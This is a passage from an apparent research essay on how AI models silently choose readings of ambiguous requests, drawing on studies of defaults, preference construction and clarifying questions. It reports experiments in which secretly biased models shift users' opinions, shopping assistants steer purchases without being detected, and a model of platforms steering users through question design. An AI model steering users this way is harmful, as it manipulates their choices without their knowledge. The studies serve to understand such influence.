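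The 79% figure is too high as an estimate of how often users overlook a problem. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction was 50%. Even then, a user who says nothing may have noticed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops without resolving the user's problem. A tenant who sees that the email is wrong, closes the window and writes a better one by hand would count as a walkaway, and would look the same in the logs as one who never saw the problem.

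The classifications are also uncertain, because nobody asked the users what they had wanted. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa for silent mismatches was 0.73 when both models worked from the same summary of each conversation, but 0.50 when they read the conversations themselves. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how clear these cases are.

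Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, and visible failures with software development. This fits the high rate of complaints that Baumann and colleagues found among programmers. It also suggests that inattention depends on whether the work shows the user that something is wrong. Code may produce an error message, but users can check a letter only against what they had in mind.

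Newer models fail less often, so users have fewer problems to overlook. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to four more recent models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of replies containing a silent assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, but the model judges agreed poorly on that label (kappa 0.20), so the size of that drop is unreliable. The overall improvement may partly explain why so few of Jin and colleagues' participants retried a request.

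The strongest available data on default readings measure how often users don't object to them, which can happen for several reasons. Inattention is the most natural explanation, since users aren't shown other readings, but these data can't separate it from the other causes.

### Where the pension comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference from a pension default is that an assistant's user doesn't see the alternatives, but revealing them may not change the user's choice. In the Afghan savings trial, most employees kept the option they started with, although they knew they could switch. Similarly, a tenant who learns that a formal complaint was possible may still send the repair request, perhaps because it seems better.

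Procrastination is an important cause of inertia in saving, but it should matter much less for a draft. Present bias can lead employees to put off changing a savings rate from one payday to the next. The tenant has to decide once the email is ready to send, and correcting it after that means writing to the landlord again. If an agent sends the email itself, the tenant loses the chance to correct it easily.

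Default readings also recur. An employee may face one default savings rate for years, while a regular user of an assistant may encounter several default readings a day, most of them trivial. With repetition, users could learn to notice these readings, but they could also form a habit of phrasing requests in a way that leaves out the same detail every time.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that such habits form quickly. They studied about 140,000 conversations between ChatGPT and 7,955 users in 2023 and 2024, separating what people asked for from the words around the request, such as "please" or "I need". For regular users, the average number of different types after *i* conversations was close to

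tasks = 0.645 × *i* + 0.898

phrasings = 1.004 × ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, these formulas give about 14 types of task but only 3.5 ways of phrasing a request. Most of the variety in phrasing appeared within the first five or so conversations. People also tended to reuse their early wording. Those who had used "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

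Zhu and colleagues still found a strong association after allowing for the fact that some users are more polite than others, but they don't claim that it is causal. Users' habits were not permanent, since they began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study's main limitation here is that it concerns how people ask, not whether they accept the answer, so it is only indirectly relevant to default readings. If a user habitually types instructions without stating their purpose, the assistant will often have to supply one, and the user may get the same kind of reading for years without ever having chosen it.

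An assistant can also fit its reading to one person, which an employer with a single default rate cannot do. If the tenant's earlier messages make a repair request the likely meaning, keeping that reading isn't evidence of inertia, which is another reason low correction rates are hard to interpret. Personal fit might also strengthen implied endorsement, because a user who has seen an assistant use stored memories correctly may assume that it also had a personal reason for its latest reading, even when it guessed.

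### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies randomly assigned the reading of an ambiguous request while keeping answer quality the same. Morabito and colleagues came closest, but they varied the description of the model.

An experiment that varied the reading itself could use the landlord email. Every participant would read about the same cold flat and submit the same short request. The researchers would prepare a repair request and a formal complaint in advance, and revise them until independent readers rated both as equally well written and equally suited to their purpose. Chance would decide which one each participant received. Participants could then ask for as many changes as they liked before submitting a final email. The default effect would be

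*D* = *P*(complaint submitted | complaint drafted) − *P*(complaint submitted | repair drafted)

where *P* is the share of participants in each group. If 70% submit a complaint after receiving one and 30% do so after receiving a repair request, *D* is 40 percentage points. As in the comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, this is the difference between two opposite defaults.

To find out why people keep the draft, the researchers would also vary what accompanies it.

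| Version | What the participant sees | Explanations it should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| A | The draft alone | None |
| B | The draft and a sentence naming the other email | Inattention |
| C | As in B, with a note that chance chose the draft | Inattention, endorsement |
| D | As in B, with a button that swaps the emails | Inattention, effort of correcting |
| E | As in B, with both the note and the button | Inattention, endorsement, effort of correcting |
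| F | As in E, with both emails shown in full | The same, and the effort of imagining the other email |

A much smaller default effect in version B than in version A would point to inattention. If the note reduced the effect further, in C compared with B or in E compared with D, some participants had probably been treating the draft as advice. If the button reduced the effect, some had probably been keeping the draft because of the effort of correcting it. Any effect that remained in version F would be hard to attribute to anything except the draft's role as a reference point, although some participants might still not bother to read both emails.

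The versions would not separate the reasons perfectly. Naming the other email draws attention to it, but also suggests that the assistant was unsure, which could weaken the endorsement. A button makes the alternative easier to get, but also reminds people of it. The note and the button therefore appear both separately and together, and every version except A names the other email.

The experiment would need about 9,400 participants. With *n* participants in each group, the standard error of the difference between two versions' default effects is at most 1/√*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so *n* must be 784. Six versions with two drafts each make 12 groups of that size. Recruiting that many people is expensive for a university, but Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate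 that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a large AI company could run a similar test on a tiny fraction of its traffic.

Participants with no flat and no landlord may not care which email they submit, and people with weak preferences tend to keep defaults. The researchers could randomly assign some participants the goal of seeking a rent reduction. If these participants still submitted the repair request, they would clearly have kept a reading that did not suit them. The same choice would be harder to call a mistake for participants without a stated goal, because the draft may have helped them decide what to ask for.

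## Can a default reading shape what a user wants?

If an assistant drafts a formal complaint for a tenant who wants a repair, the tenant can notice the mismatch, but a tenant who hasn't decided what to ask for has no existing wish to check the draft against. If the undecided tenant sends the complaint, the draft may have helped form the wish it seems to satisfy. Psychologists have long argued that people form many preferences while choosing, and recent experiments have found that writing with AI can change the opinions people report. It is less clear whether an assistant's reading of a request can change what a user wants.

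### Preferences formed while choosing

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people construct their preferences on the spot when a decision is complex or unfamiliar, such as choosing a career or a surgical treatment, and that the way someone asks the question affects the result. This contradicts the assumption in traditional economic theory that people have a complete ranking of their options and pick the highest. Slovic thinks people can still construct reasonable preferences if they weigh their reasons carefully.

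The classic evidence is preference reversal, in which people rank the same two options in opposite orders depending on the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested this in a Las Vegas casino with 44 people who played for real money. Players first chose between two bets, such as these:

- A safer bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
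- A long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. Players later saw each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, under rules that gave them no advantage from overstating that price.

In 484 usable comparisons, players chose the safer bet 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81%) they then put a higher price on the long shot. They chose the long shot the other 255 times and priced the safer bet higher in only 25 of those cases (10%). Careless answers would not produce such a lopsided pattern.

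Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the odds. The long shot's 79-chip prize therefore pushes its price up, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections to preference reversals and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent, but a tenant writing one email to a landlord has none of these aids.

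One objection is that the gamblers preferred the safer bet and just priced the long shot badly. Later experiments that Slovic describes partly support this, since prices that were too high for the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of reversals. But "too high" means higher than the same person's choices implied, and we can't tell from the data whether the choice or the price was the mistake. Either way, the experiments show that a question can change which option people put first, but not that it can leave someone with a lasting new wish.

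### The undecided tenant

Suppose a tenant has been cold for three weeks and wants it to stop, but has not thought about money. The assistant writes a formal complaint that claims 30% off the rent for those weeks. The tenant learns from it that a reduction may be possible and sees reasons for one. The percentage may also draw attention to money, much as setting a price drew the gamblers' attention to the possible winnings. A friendly repair request would draw attention to the boiler and to staying on good terms with the landlord. Query theory similarly predicts that the tenant would think first of reasons for sending whichever email the assistant had written.

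With either email, the tenant could honestly say afterwards that it was what they wanted, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the assistant chose the better reading.

By contrast, another tenant may have already decided to avoid a dispute because the lease is up for renewal. This tenant might still send the complaint out of haste or inattention but would be acting against an existing wish and might regret it.

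Asking the undecided tenant a question isn't neutral either, since "Do you want a repair or money back?" also introduces the idea of money. Slovic reports that the philosopher MacLean makes a similar argument about doctors. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps construct them. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient.

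### Writing with an opinionated model

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whenever they paused. The model had hidden instructions to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

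Participants who wrote with a model were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the model's side. Their answers to a survey later in the same session also shifted. Of those who had written with the model favourable to social media, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The model critical of social media shifted answers by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

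Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model, so most had not simply pasted in its text. The posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, which suggests that some accepted suggestions for convenience. But the posts of those who took four to six minutes also shifted, about half as much.

The change in survey answers was modest, and Jakesch and colleagues did not check whether it lasted. They also set up the model to be strongly one-sided, so an ordinary assistant may have less influence. Participants did not seem to be trying to please the researchers, since only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

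A larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote about social issues, some with suggestions from a secretly biased model. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views again moved towards the model's. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a brief summary from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, a figure best treated as approximate.

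Naaman told Scientific American that people's attitudes still shifted when the researchers warned them about the AI's bias, either before or after they wrote. These warnings were general, and a tenant might respond differently to a sentence that describes the other email the assistant could have written.

The study also found that biased writing suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The article attributes the effect to people writing the biased views themselves. If that is right, a tenant who only reads a finished complaint should be less affected than one who writes it with the assistant's help. But Particle.news reports that views shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text, so writing the words cannot be the whole explanation.

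### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

If people construct preferences mainly when they have no settled view, AI text should affect them more on unfamiliar topics. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The paper presents a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. In one experiment (1,007 people), participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another (894 people), they imagined a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared them with people who read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

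| Experiment | Change in attitudes compared with reading a story | Change compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 standard deviations | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security, so people probably had more chance to form a view on it. In the science funding experiment, attitudes shifted by 0.32 and 0.21 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject, and hardly at all among the rest. The difference between these groups was less consistent in the satellite experiment.

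This fits the theory of constructed preferences, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not vary how settled people's views were, and the two experiments differed in other ways. They also measured attitudes only right after the writing task.

All of these experiments varied the opinion or story in the AI's text, not how the AI read an ambiguous request, so they are only indirect evidence about default readings. The formal complaint resembles the opinionated suggestions because it contains an argument that the tenant deserves money back. The repair request never mentions a rent reduction, and these experiments did not test whether leaving something out can make people want it less.

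### When users resist

People don't accept everything an AI writes for them. In informal tests of an early version of their system, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that users objected when it attributed feelings to them, such as by completing "I was" with an emotion they did not have. This complaint was so common that the researchers told the system to stop describing users' thoughts and feelings. In the later experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or about 17%.

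People can easily reject a false statement about how they feel, because they already know how they feel. A tenant who hasn't decided whether to seek a rent reduction has no settled preference to check the AI's reading against. Rejecting the AI's words may not prevent its influence either, since the amount of AI text that study participants accepted was unrelated to their attitudes afterwards.

Users may also treat a first result as a test. Pyae (2026), in *From Prompts to Worlds*, observed 24 people using Marble, a commercial tool that turns a written description into a 3D scene. Several began with deliberately broad descriptions to see how the system would respond. Someone who does this is unlikely to mistake the first scene for what they wanted all along. However, these users were mainly trying to learn how the tool worked, not what they wanted.

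Many users already had a clear idea, such as a family gathering at Christmas, and knew what they wanted to change in the result. Pyae also argues that users developed their intentions as they discovered what the system could do. Both can be true because a person may be sure about the Christmas tree but have no view on the room's layout until they see one.

The same study shows why the last result a user accepts may not be what they wanted. Each scene took about 8 to 16 minutes to generate and used credits. Pyae found that people often stopped because they ran out of time or credits, not because they were satisfied. Someone looking only at a log of the final scenes could not tell which users were satisfied and which had run out. The sample was small and mostly students.

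### Discovering, adopting and settling

Suppose three tenants each receive the formal complaint as a draft, correct the date and send it. The log looks the same for all three, and a developer who counts accepted drafts would record three successes.

After reading the complaint, the first tenant realises that they want a rent reduction, and they would have reached the same view after seeing both emails in either order. The second tenant also now wants the reduction, but would have wanted only a repair if the repair request had come first. The third accepts the complaint even though they would still prefer the repair request, because they don't think it is worth another message.

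| Outcome | If offered an effortless swap before sending | If the repair request had come first |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering | Keeps the complaint | Chooses the complaint after seeing both |
| Adopting | Keeps the complaint | Keeps the repair request |
| Settling | Takes the repair request | Keeps the repair request |

Asking tenants how sure they are would not reliably distinguish these outcomes. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), students rated the strength of their preferences from 1 to 4. Those who chose the safer bet rated theirs 3.10 on average when they later contradicted themselves, and 3.06 when they did not. Asking tenants whether the draft changed their minds would also be unreliable, since most participants who wrote with the opinionated model did not think it had influenced their argument.

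A better measure is a second choice that takes no effort. Researchers would randomly assign undecided tenants a complaint or a repair request, as in the experiment proposed in the previous section. After the tenants finished editing, the researchers would show them both emails side by side, in random order, and ask which one to send.

Suppose, as before, that 70% of tenants who received the complaint were ready to send a complaint, compared with 30% of those who received the repair request. In the second choice, 55% of the first group and 35% of the second choose the complaint. The gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20, which suggests that about half of the original default effect came from settling. The remaining 20 points suggest adoption, because keeping the original draft no longer saves effort. If nobody reacts against a draft by wanting the opposite, 35% of tenants would choose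 the complaint whichever email they saw first, which is discovery for those who were undecided at the start.

This method estimates how common each outcome is, but it cannot show which outcome applies to a particular tenant, because each tenant can receive only one draft first. Some tenants might also favour the email they had just edited because it was familiar. Asking tenants to choose again a week later, without marking which email was the original draft, would show whether an adopted wish lasts.

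The Afghan savings trial included something close to this follow-up, when the employer removed the default and asked everyone to choose. The gap in participation shrank from 40 percentage points to 10. Much of the original effect had therefore depended on the default staying in place, but some employees seem to have come to want to save. The comparison is rough because matching contributions stopped at the same time. Those employees had also watched their savings grow for six months, whereas a tenant may spend only a minute reading an email.

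## What changes when the assistant states its assumption or asks?

An assistant that writes a repair request for the tenant can add "I assumed you want a repair, but I can write a formal complaint instead." It can also ask about the purpose before writing, which assistants seldom do unprompted. Either response seems to give the tenant back a choice that is lost when the assistant picks an interpretation without saying so. But experiments on ordinary defaults suggest that telling people about a default often leaves much of its effect in place and sometimes strengthens it, and people who have answered clarifying questions check the result less.

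### Warning people about a default

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, people who learn about a default should resist it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with advance directives, forms in which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The participants were graduates of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times, aged about 50 on average, and the directive was imaginary. (The paper gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another.)

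Participants chose a general goal for their care and then decided on five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. They could accept each treatment, decline it in favour of comfort or leave the decision to someone else. Participants randomly received a form with either the life-prolonging answers or the comfort answers already ticked. Some read a note before they began, and the others read it after they finished. The note explained what a default is and said that another group had a form with the opposite answers ticked. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

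The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| Form | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, no default, note read after the first form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning seems to have removed a little under half of the default effect, but the reduction is uncertain, and a later review by other researchers describes the warning's effect as not significant. Neither the default nor the warning changed participants' choice of general goal, and over three quarters of every group chose comfort. Participants apparently had much firmer views about how they wanted to die than about dialysis.

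Implied endorsement is an unlikely cause of the remaining gap, because people learned from the note that others had the opposite default. Effort is also an unlikely cause of the gap on the second form, since changing an answer took no more work than repeating it. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have led people to think about the treatments in a way that supported its answers. People may also like to agree with what they said a few minutes earlier.

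### When an explanation strengthens the default

In that experiment, the researchers explained the default without favouring any option. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019) studied what happens when the organisation that set the default explains it and says what it wants, in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*. In two experiments, participants imagined joining a master's programme and finding that the university had already registered them for some optional courses, which they could change with a paper form. One group received no explanation. Another read a notice in which the university said that defaults influence people and that it had preselected the courses it wanted students to take. A third group imagined working out the same things after reading an article about defaults.

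| Share who opted out | No explanation | University explained | Worked it out themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (246 people) | 51% | 38% | 53% |
| Second experiment (237 people) | 80% | 65% | 76% |

In a third experiment, 179 people chose which of several psychology studies to take part in, knowing only how long each would last. When nothing was preselected, 11% chose the study lasting 8 to 10 minutes. That rose to 27% when it was the default and to 47% when a note also explained why it was the default. Participants believed the choice was real, although no study followed. With only about 60 people in each group, the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

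People who imagined working out the default for themselves opted out about as often as those who knew nothing about it, so knowing about the default did not make people keep it. The explanation had to come from the university. In the second experiment, students who received the explanation felt slightly less deceived, and those who felt less deceived opted out less often. This supports the idea that openness makes people more cooperative, but the researchers did not vary how deceived students felt. The university also used the notice to say what it wanted, which made its implied endorsement explicit. *Transparent defaulting*, a dissertation that includes these experiments, reports that a default and an explanation together have a stronger effect than either alone, so the explicit endorsement is probably not the whole cause.

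Explanations do not always help. Bruns and colleagues (2018) gave 498 students €10 each and let them donate part of it to buy and retire carbon emission licences. A default of €8 raised donations. Telling students that the default might influence them, that its purpose was to raise donations, or both, made no significant difference. Paunov and colleagues suspect that an explanation cannot persuade people to accept a default that costs them so much. They also expect disclosure to work less well if people think a regulation required it, or if the default benefits whoever set it.

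### What a stated assumption adds

The assistant's wording may therefore matter a good deal. "I assumed you want a repair" resembles the neutral note on the medical form, and might slightly weaken the tenant's attachment to the draft. "I assumed you want a repair, because a friendly request usually gets a faster result" resembles the university's notice. Even if the reason is true, it could persuade some tenants to keep the draft when they would otherwise have asked for the complaint.

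These experiments differ greatly from the landlord email, however, because the participants already knew they had other options. Everyone who filled in the medical form could see the unticked boxes, and the students knew that other courses existed. The notes gave them information only about influence. The words "I can write a formal complaint instead" introduce an option the tenant may not have considered. If inattention is a major reason why people keep default readings, naming the other reading should have a larger effect than these experiments suggest. A vaguer sentence, such as "I had to make some assumptions", would be closer to a general warning and would probably have less effect.

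The most relevant evidence from conversations with AI concerns advertising. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 61.2% of shoppers selected a promoted product when an assistant tried to persuade them. Labelling those products "Sponsored" and telling shoppers beforehand that the assistant would promote some products lowered the figure only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Shoppers knew that other products existed, but a short label had to counteract an assistant actively arguing for particular ones. The landlord email is a milder case because the repair request does not argue against a rent reduction, though it still gives several paragraphs to one reading and only one sentence to the other.

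### What happens after an assistant asks

A clarifying question gives the assistant information it would otherwise have to guess, which should improve the final answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether being asked also changes how people read that answer. Half of the 180 participants used an assistant that asked two questions before answering, and the other half received an answer straight away.

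Each participant made three everyday decisions from a pool of six, which included choosing a smart lock, renting a flat in Chicago and planning a night in New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference the request left open. For example, someone had to install the lock within a week, but the request didn't specify whether the participant wanted to do it themselves or pay a professional. The assistant's questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts.

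The researchers wrote the requests and prepared all the answers in advance, as paragraphs that they could combine to match each participant's replies. When the assistant had asked nothing, the answer was based on a preference chosen at random. One of the three answers met every requirement. The other two each broke one requirement, which participants could identify by checking the answer against the list beside it. In one faulty answer about the smart lock, the assistant respected a participant's wish to install the lock themselves but recommended one that takes two weeks to arrive.

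In the group that answered questions, one of the two errors concerned a part the assistant had asked about, and the other concerned the one part it had not asked about. Participants could accept an answer unchanged, or mark paragraphs and write what they wanted changed.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
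| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted | 39% | 52% |
| Answers followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |
| Requests based on personal preference | 19% | 11% |

All these differences were statistically significant. After the assistant asked questions, people also felt that it understood their needs better and felt less need to double-check. Their general trust in it did not change significantly.

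Part of the increase in acceptance is welcome. When the assistant didn't ask questions, its answer could meet every requirement but assume the wrong preference, so a participant might have good reason to change it. The drop in requests based on preference suggests that questions prevented some of these mismatches. However, participants also accepted more answers that broke a requirement they had just read, which a better match with their preferences does not justify.

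The questions did not make people worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without the questions and 24 points with them. They seem to have become more willing to accept answers in general. The harm this does depends on the share of answers that are faulty, which was two thirds in the experiment. If an assistant is nearly always right, accepting its answers quickly will usually save time, though the review times don't include the time spent answering the questions.

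### A question covers less than it seems to

People who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of the assistant's answers that had an error in a part it had asked about, and correctly described the error in 23% of cases. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and correctly described the error in 37% of cases. People who received no questions accepted 39% of answers with errors, which is close to that 43%, so most of the extra acceptance of errors came from the parts the assistant had asked about.

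Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that people in conversation ask and answer questions to confirm that they understand each other, then treat the matter as settled. A participant who has discussed installation may feel that it is settled, although the discussion covered only who would do it, not when. The second is that people may relax when they see their own preference reflected in the text. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the assistant always used the replies it received. Researchers could separate them by collecting people's preferences a week earlier, so that an assistant could personalise its answer without asking questions in the conversation.

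Participants may also have noticed an error and let it pass. In 24% of the cases where people later said they had noticed the error, they had not marked the faulty paragraph for changes. But some may have misremembered, or claimed to have noticed an error that the researchers had just explained to them.

The decisions were simulated, and people might check more carefully if they actually had to live with a lock that arrived late. Participants also knew they were in a study and had a list of requirements, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users. The errors all broke stated requirements, so the experiment does not directly show how people treat a wrong guess about something they never mentioned. It also cannot show whether asking leads to fewer bad outcomes overall, because the researchers fixed the number of errors, whereas a real assistant that asks good questions should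 make fewer of them.

The most relevant result for the tenant is probably the contrast between what the assistant asked about and what it didn't. Suppose the assistant asks "Do you want a repair or money back?" and the tenant chooses money. The assistant still has to decide how much to claim and for which weeks, and it may rely on default readings for both. Because the tenant has just discussed the topic, they may be less likely to check these details than if the assistant had written the complaint without asking anything.

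Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants apply extra checks to the parts of an answer that use a user's replies, and show which requirements they checked and which points they assumed. They also suggest asking users to compare the finished answer with their needs. Some evidence indicates that questions can encourage thought as well as replace it. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions rather than statements. Those questions were about reasoning, whereas clarifying questions are normally only about preferences.

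### Questions as choice architecture

An assistant that asks a question has already decided what to ask about. If it asks "How formal should the email be?", the tenant chooses the tone, but the assistant still chooses the purpose. If the tenant answers "polite" and receives a polite repair request, they have made an active choice about a minor point. They may feel consulted even though the assistant made the main decision by default.

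In one conversation in *Beyond expert users* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked mostly about points the user had already settled. The user wanted an American live-action film from the 1970s or 1980s, in English, under two hours and not rated R. Over six turns, 14 of the model's 20 questions asked the user to confirm those requirements or say how flexible they were. The paper also describes a user who said they were "open" on most remaining features, which the model took as permission to stop asking. A person may say "open" because any film will do, or because they haven't yet thought about what they would enjoy. These individual conversations do not show how common the problem is.

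When the assistant asks a question, it also chooses the options, and "Repair or money back?" leaves out a tenant who wants both. An open question such as "What would you like the email to achieve?" doesn't limit the answer in this way, but a tenant who has never heard of rent reductions cannot ask for one. A list of options can therefore inform people as well as limit them. The order of the options may matter too, since query theory predicts that people tend to favor the one they consider first.

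*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants discussed two products with a shopping assistant that subtly favoured one of them. The researchers estimate that 36% of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured that one instead, and 39% did not notice any steering. The purchases were hypothetical, and the assistant could influence people through anything it said, not just its questions.

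### Steering by questions alone

Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, isolate the influence of questions in a mathematical model. A platform knows what it earns from each of *n* items. The user does not yet know what each item is worth to them, and discovers this through the conversation. A question divides the available items into groups, and the user picks the group *S* with the highest average value,

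*v*(*S*) = (sum of the values of the items in *S*) / (number of items in *S*)

The platform then divides that group with another question, and so on until one item remains.

Suppose the items are four emails to the landlord, and the tenant values a claim for a rent reduction at 10, a repair request at 7, a request for a portable heater at 5 and notice to move out at 0. (These numbers are invented.) The assistant could first ask, "Do you want to get the flat warm, or deal with the lease and the rent?" The repair and heater emails average 6, and the rent reduction and notice average 5, so the tenant chooses warmth and then the repair request. If the assistant had grouped the rent reduction with the repair, that group would have averaged 8.5, and the tenant would have ended up claiming the reduction. Both conversations sound reasonable, and the tenant answers every question sincerely.

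The tenant in the first conversation also has no obvious reason for regret. The repair request is worth 7, more than the average of 5 for the group they rejected, and they never learned that this group contained something worth 10.

However, questions cannot lead a user to an item worth less than the average of all the items at the start, which here is 5.5. The group a user picks always has an average at least as high as the set it came from, so the average never falls. No sequence of questions can therefore bring this tenant to the heater or the notice to move out. A platform that knew the tenant's values could lead the tenant to either of the other two emails with one question: "Do you want this, or something else?"

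A platform that doesn't know a user's preferences has much less control. Suppose it earns 10 from either of two products and 1 from a third. If it always recommends the same profitable product first, it may meet a user who rejects that product and settles on the third, but who would have accepted the other profitable one if it had come first. The platform then earns 1 instead of 10. If it picks at random which of the two to recommend first, it can expect at least 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 from that user, or 55% of what it could have earned with full knowledge. Banchio and colleagues prove that with *n* items, the best random strategy guarantees more than 1/(*n* − 1) of the full-knowledge profit, and that no strategy can guarantee a higher fraction for every set of profits. With 11 items, the guarantee may be barely above 10%. An assistant with detailed memories of a user would be closer to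 full knowledge, so it could steer that user more reliably.

The model also covers platforms that can hide items. If users accept what they see at face value and have nowhere else to go, the platform does best by showing only the most profitable item. An assistant that silently picks a default reading also shows the user only one option, even when it has no interest in which email the tenant sends. If users might leave for an alternative that the platform knows nothing about, the platform does better by giving every item some chance of appearing.

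This theoretical model describes a user who is more passive than real ones. Real users often know some of what they want, and they can reply "neither" or bring up the rent themselves. The model best fits someone who is undecided and answers the questions as they come. Banchio illustrates the general point in an article for Bocconi University with an assistant that asks whether a diner prefers meat or fish. He argues that by then the assistant has already made the most important choice, which is what to ask and in which order.

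### The four responses compared

The table compares the four possible responses to the heating request by what each shows the tenant, what it requires and what may still go wrong.

| Response | What the tenant sees | What it takes from the tenant | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts silently | One email | Nothing extra | The tenant never thinks of the other email |
| States its assumption | One email and a mention of the other | A sentence to read, and a message to switch | The tenant skips the sentence or treats it as advice |
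| Offers several versions | Both emails in full | Reading and comparing them | The tenant favours the first, or needs a third |
| Asks first | The options in the question, but no email | A reply and a longer wait | The question misses what matters, or the tenant checks the email less |

Each additional uncertain detail adds one question or stated assumption, but multiplies the number of versions needed. If three details each have two possible readings, the assistant would need eight versions to cover every combination, but only three questions or three stated assumptions. Offering several versions is therefore practical mainly when one important detail is uncertain. Three stated assumptions take little space, but people often ignore supporting information. For example, participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment opened the sources for fewer than half of the answers.

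Whether the tenant has already decided what they want also matters. A tenant who already wants a rent reduction can answer a question in two words. An undecided tenant who is asked has to choose before seeing either email, and may learn more from reading both. For that tenant, a draft with a stated assumption falls between a question and a pair of drafts, because it shows one option in detail and only names the other.

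None of the experiments described here compared all four responses to the same ambiguous request. The comparison also changes if the assistant can send the email itself. The tenant can still clarify the request before the email is sent if the assistant asks a question, or if it offers several versions and waits for the tenant to pick one. A stated assumption helps only if the tenant can read it before the landlord reads the email.

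## When should an assistant guess, and which reading should it pick?

An assistant that receives the heating request has to decide whether to guess the tenant's purpose or ask about it and, if it guesses, which email to write. Economists and legal scholars have studied the same two decisions in pensions and contracts, where someone must decide whether to set a default or make people choose and, if there is a default, what it should be. Their rules apply only partly to assistants, because most of these rules assume that people know what the default is.

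### Minimising opt-outs

Thaler and Sunstein proposed in 2003 that the default should be the option the fewest people opt out of. Suppose 70 of 100 tenants want a repair request and 30 want a formal complaint, and everyone who gets the wrong email corrects it. Writing the repair request leads to 30 corrections and writing the complaint leads to 70, so the assistant should write the repair request. A developer can apply this rule without a theory of what is good for tenants.

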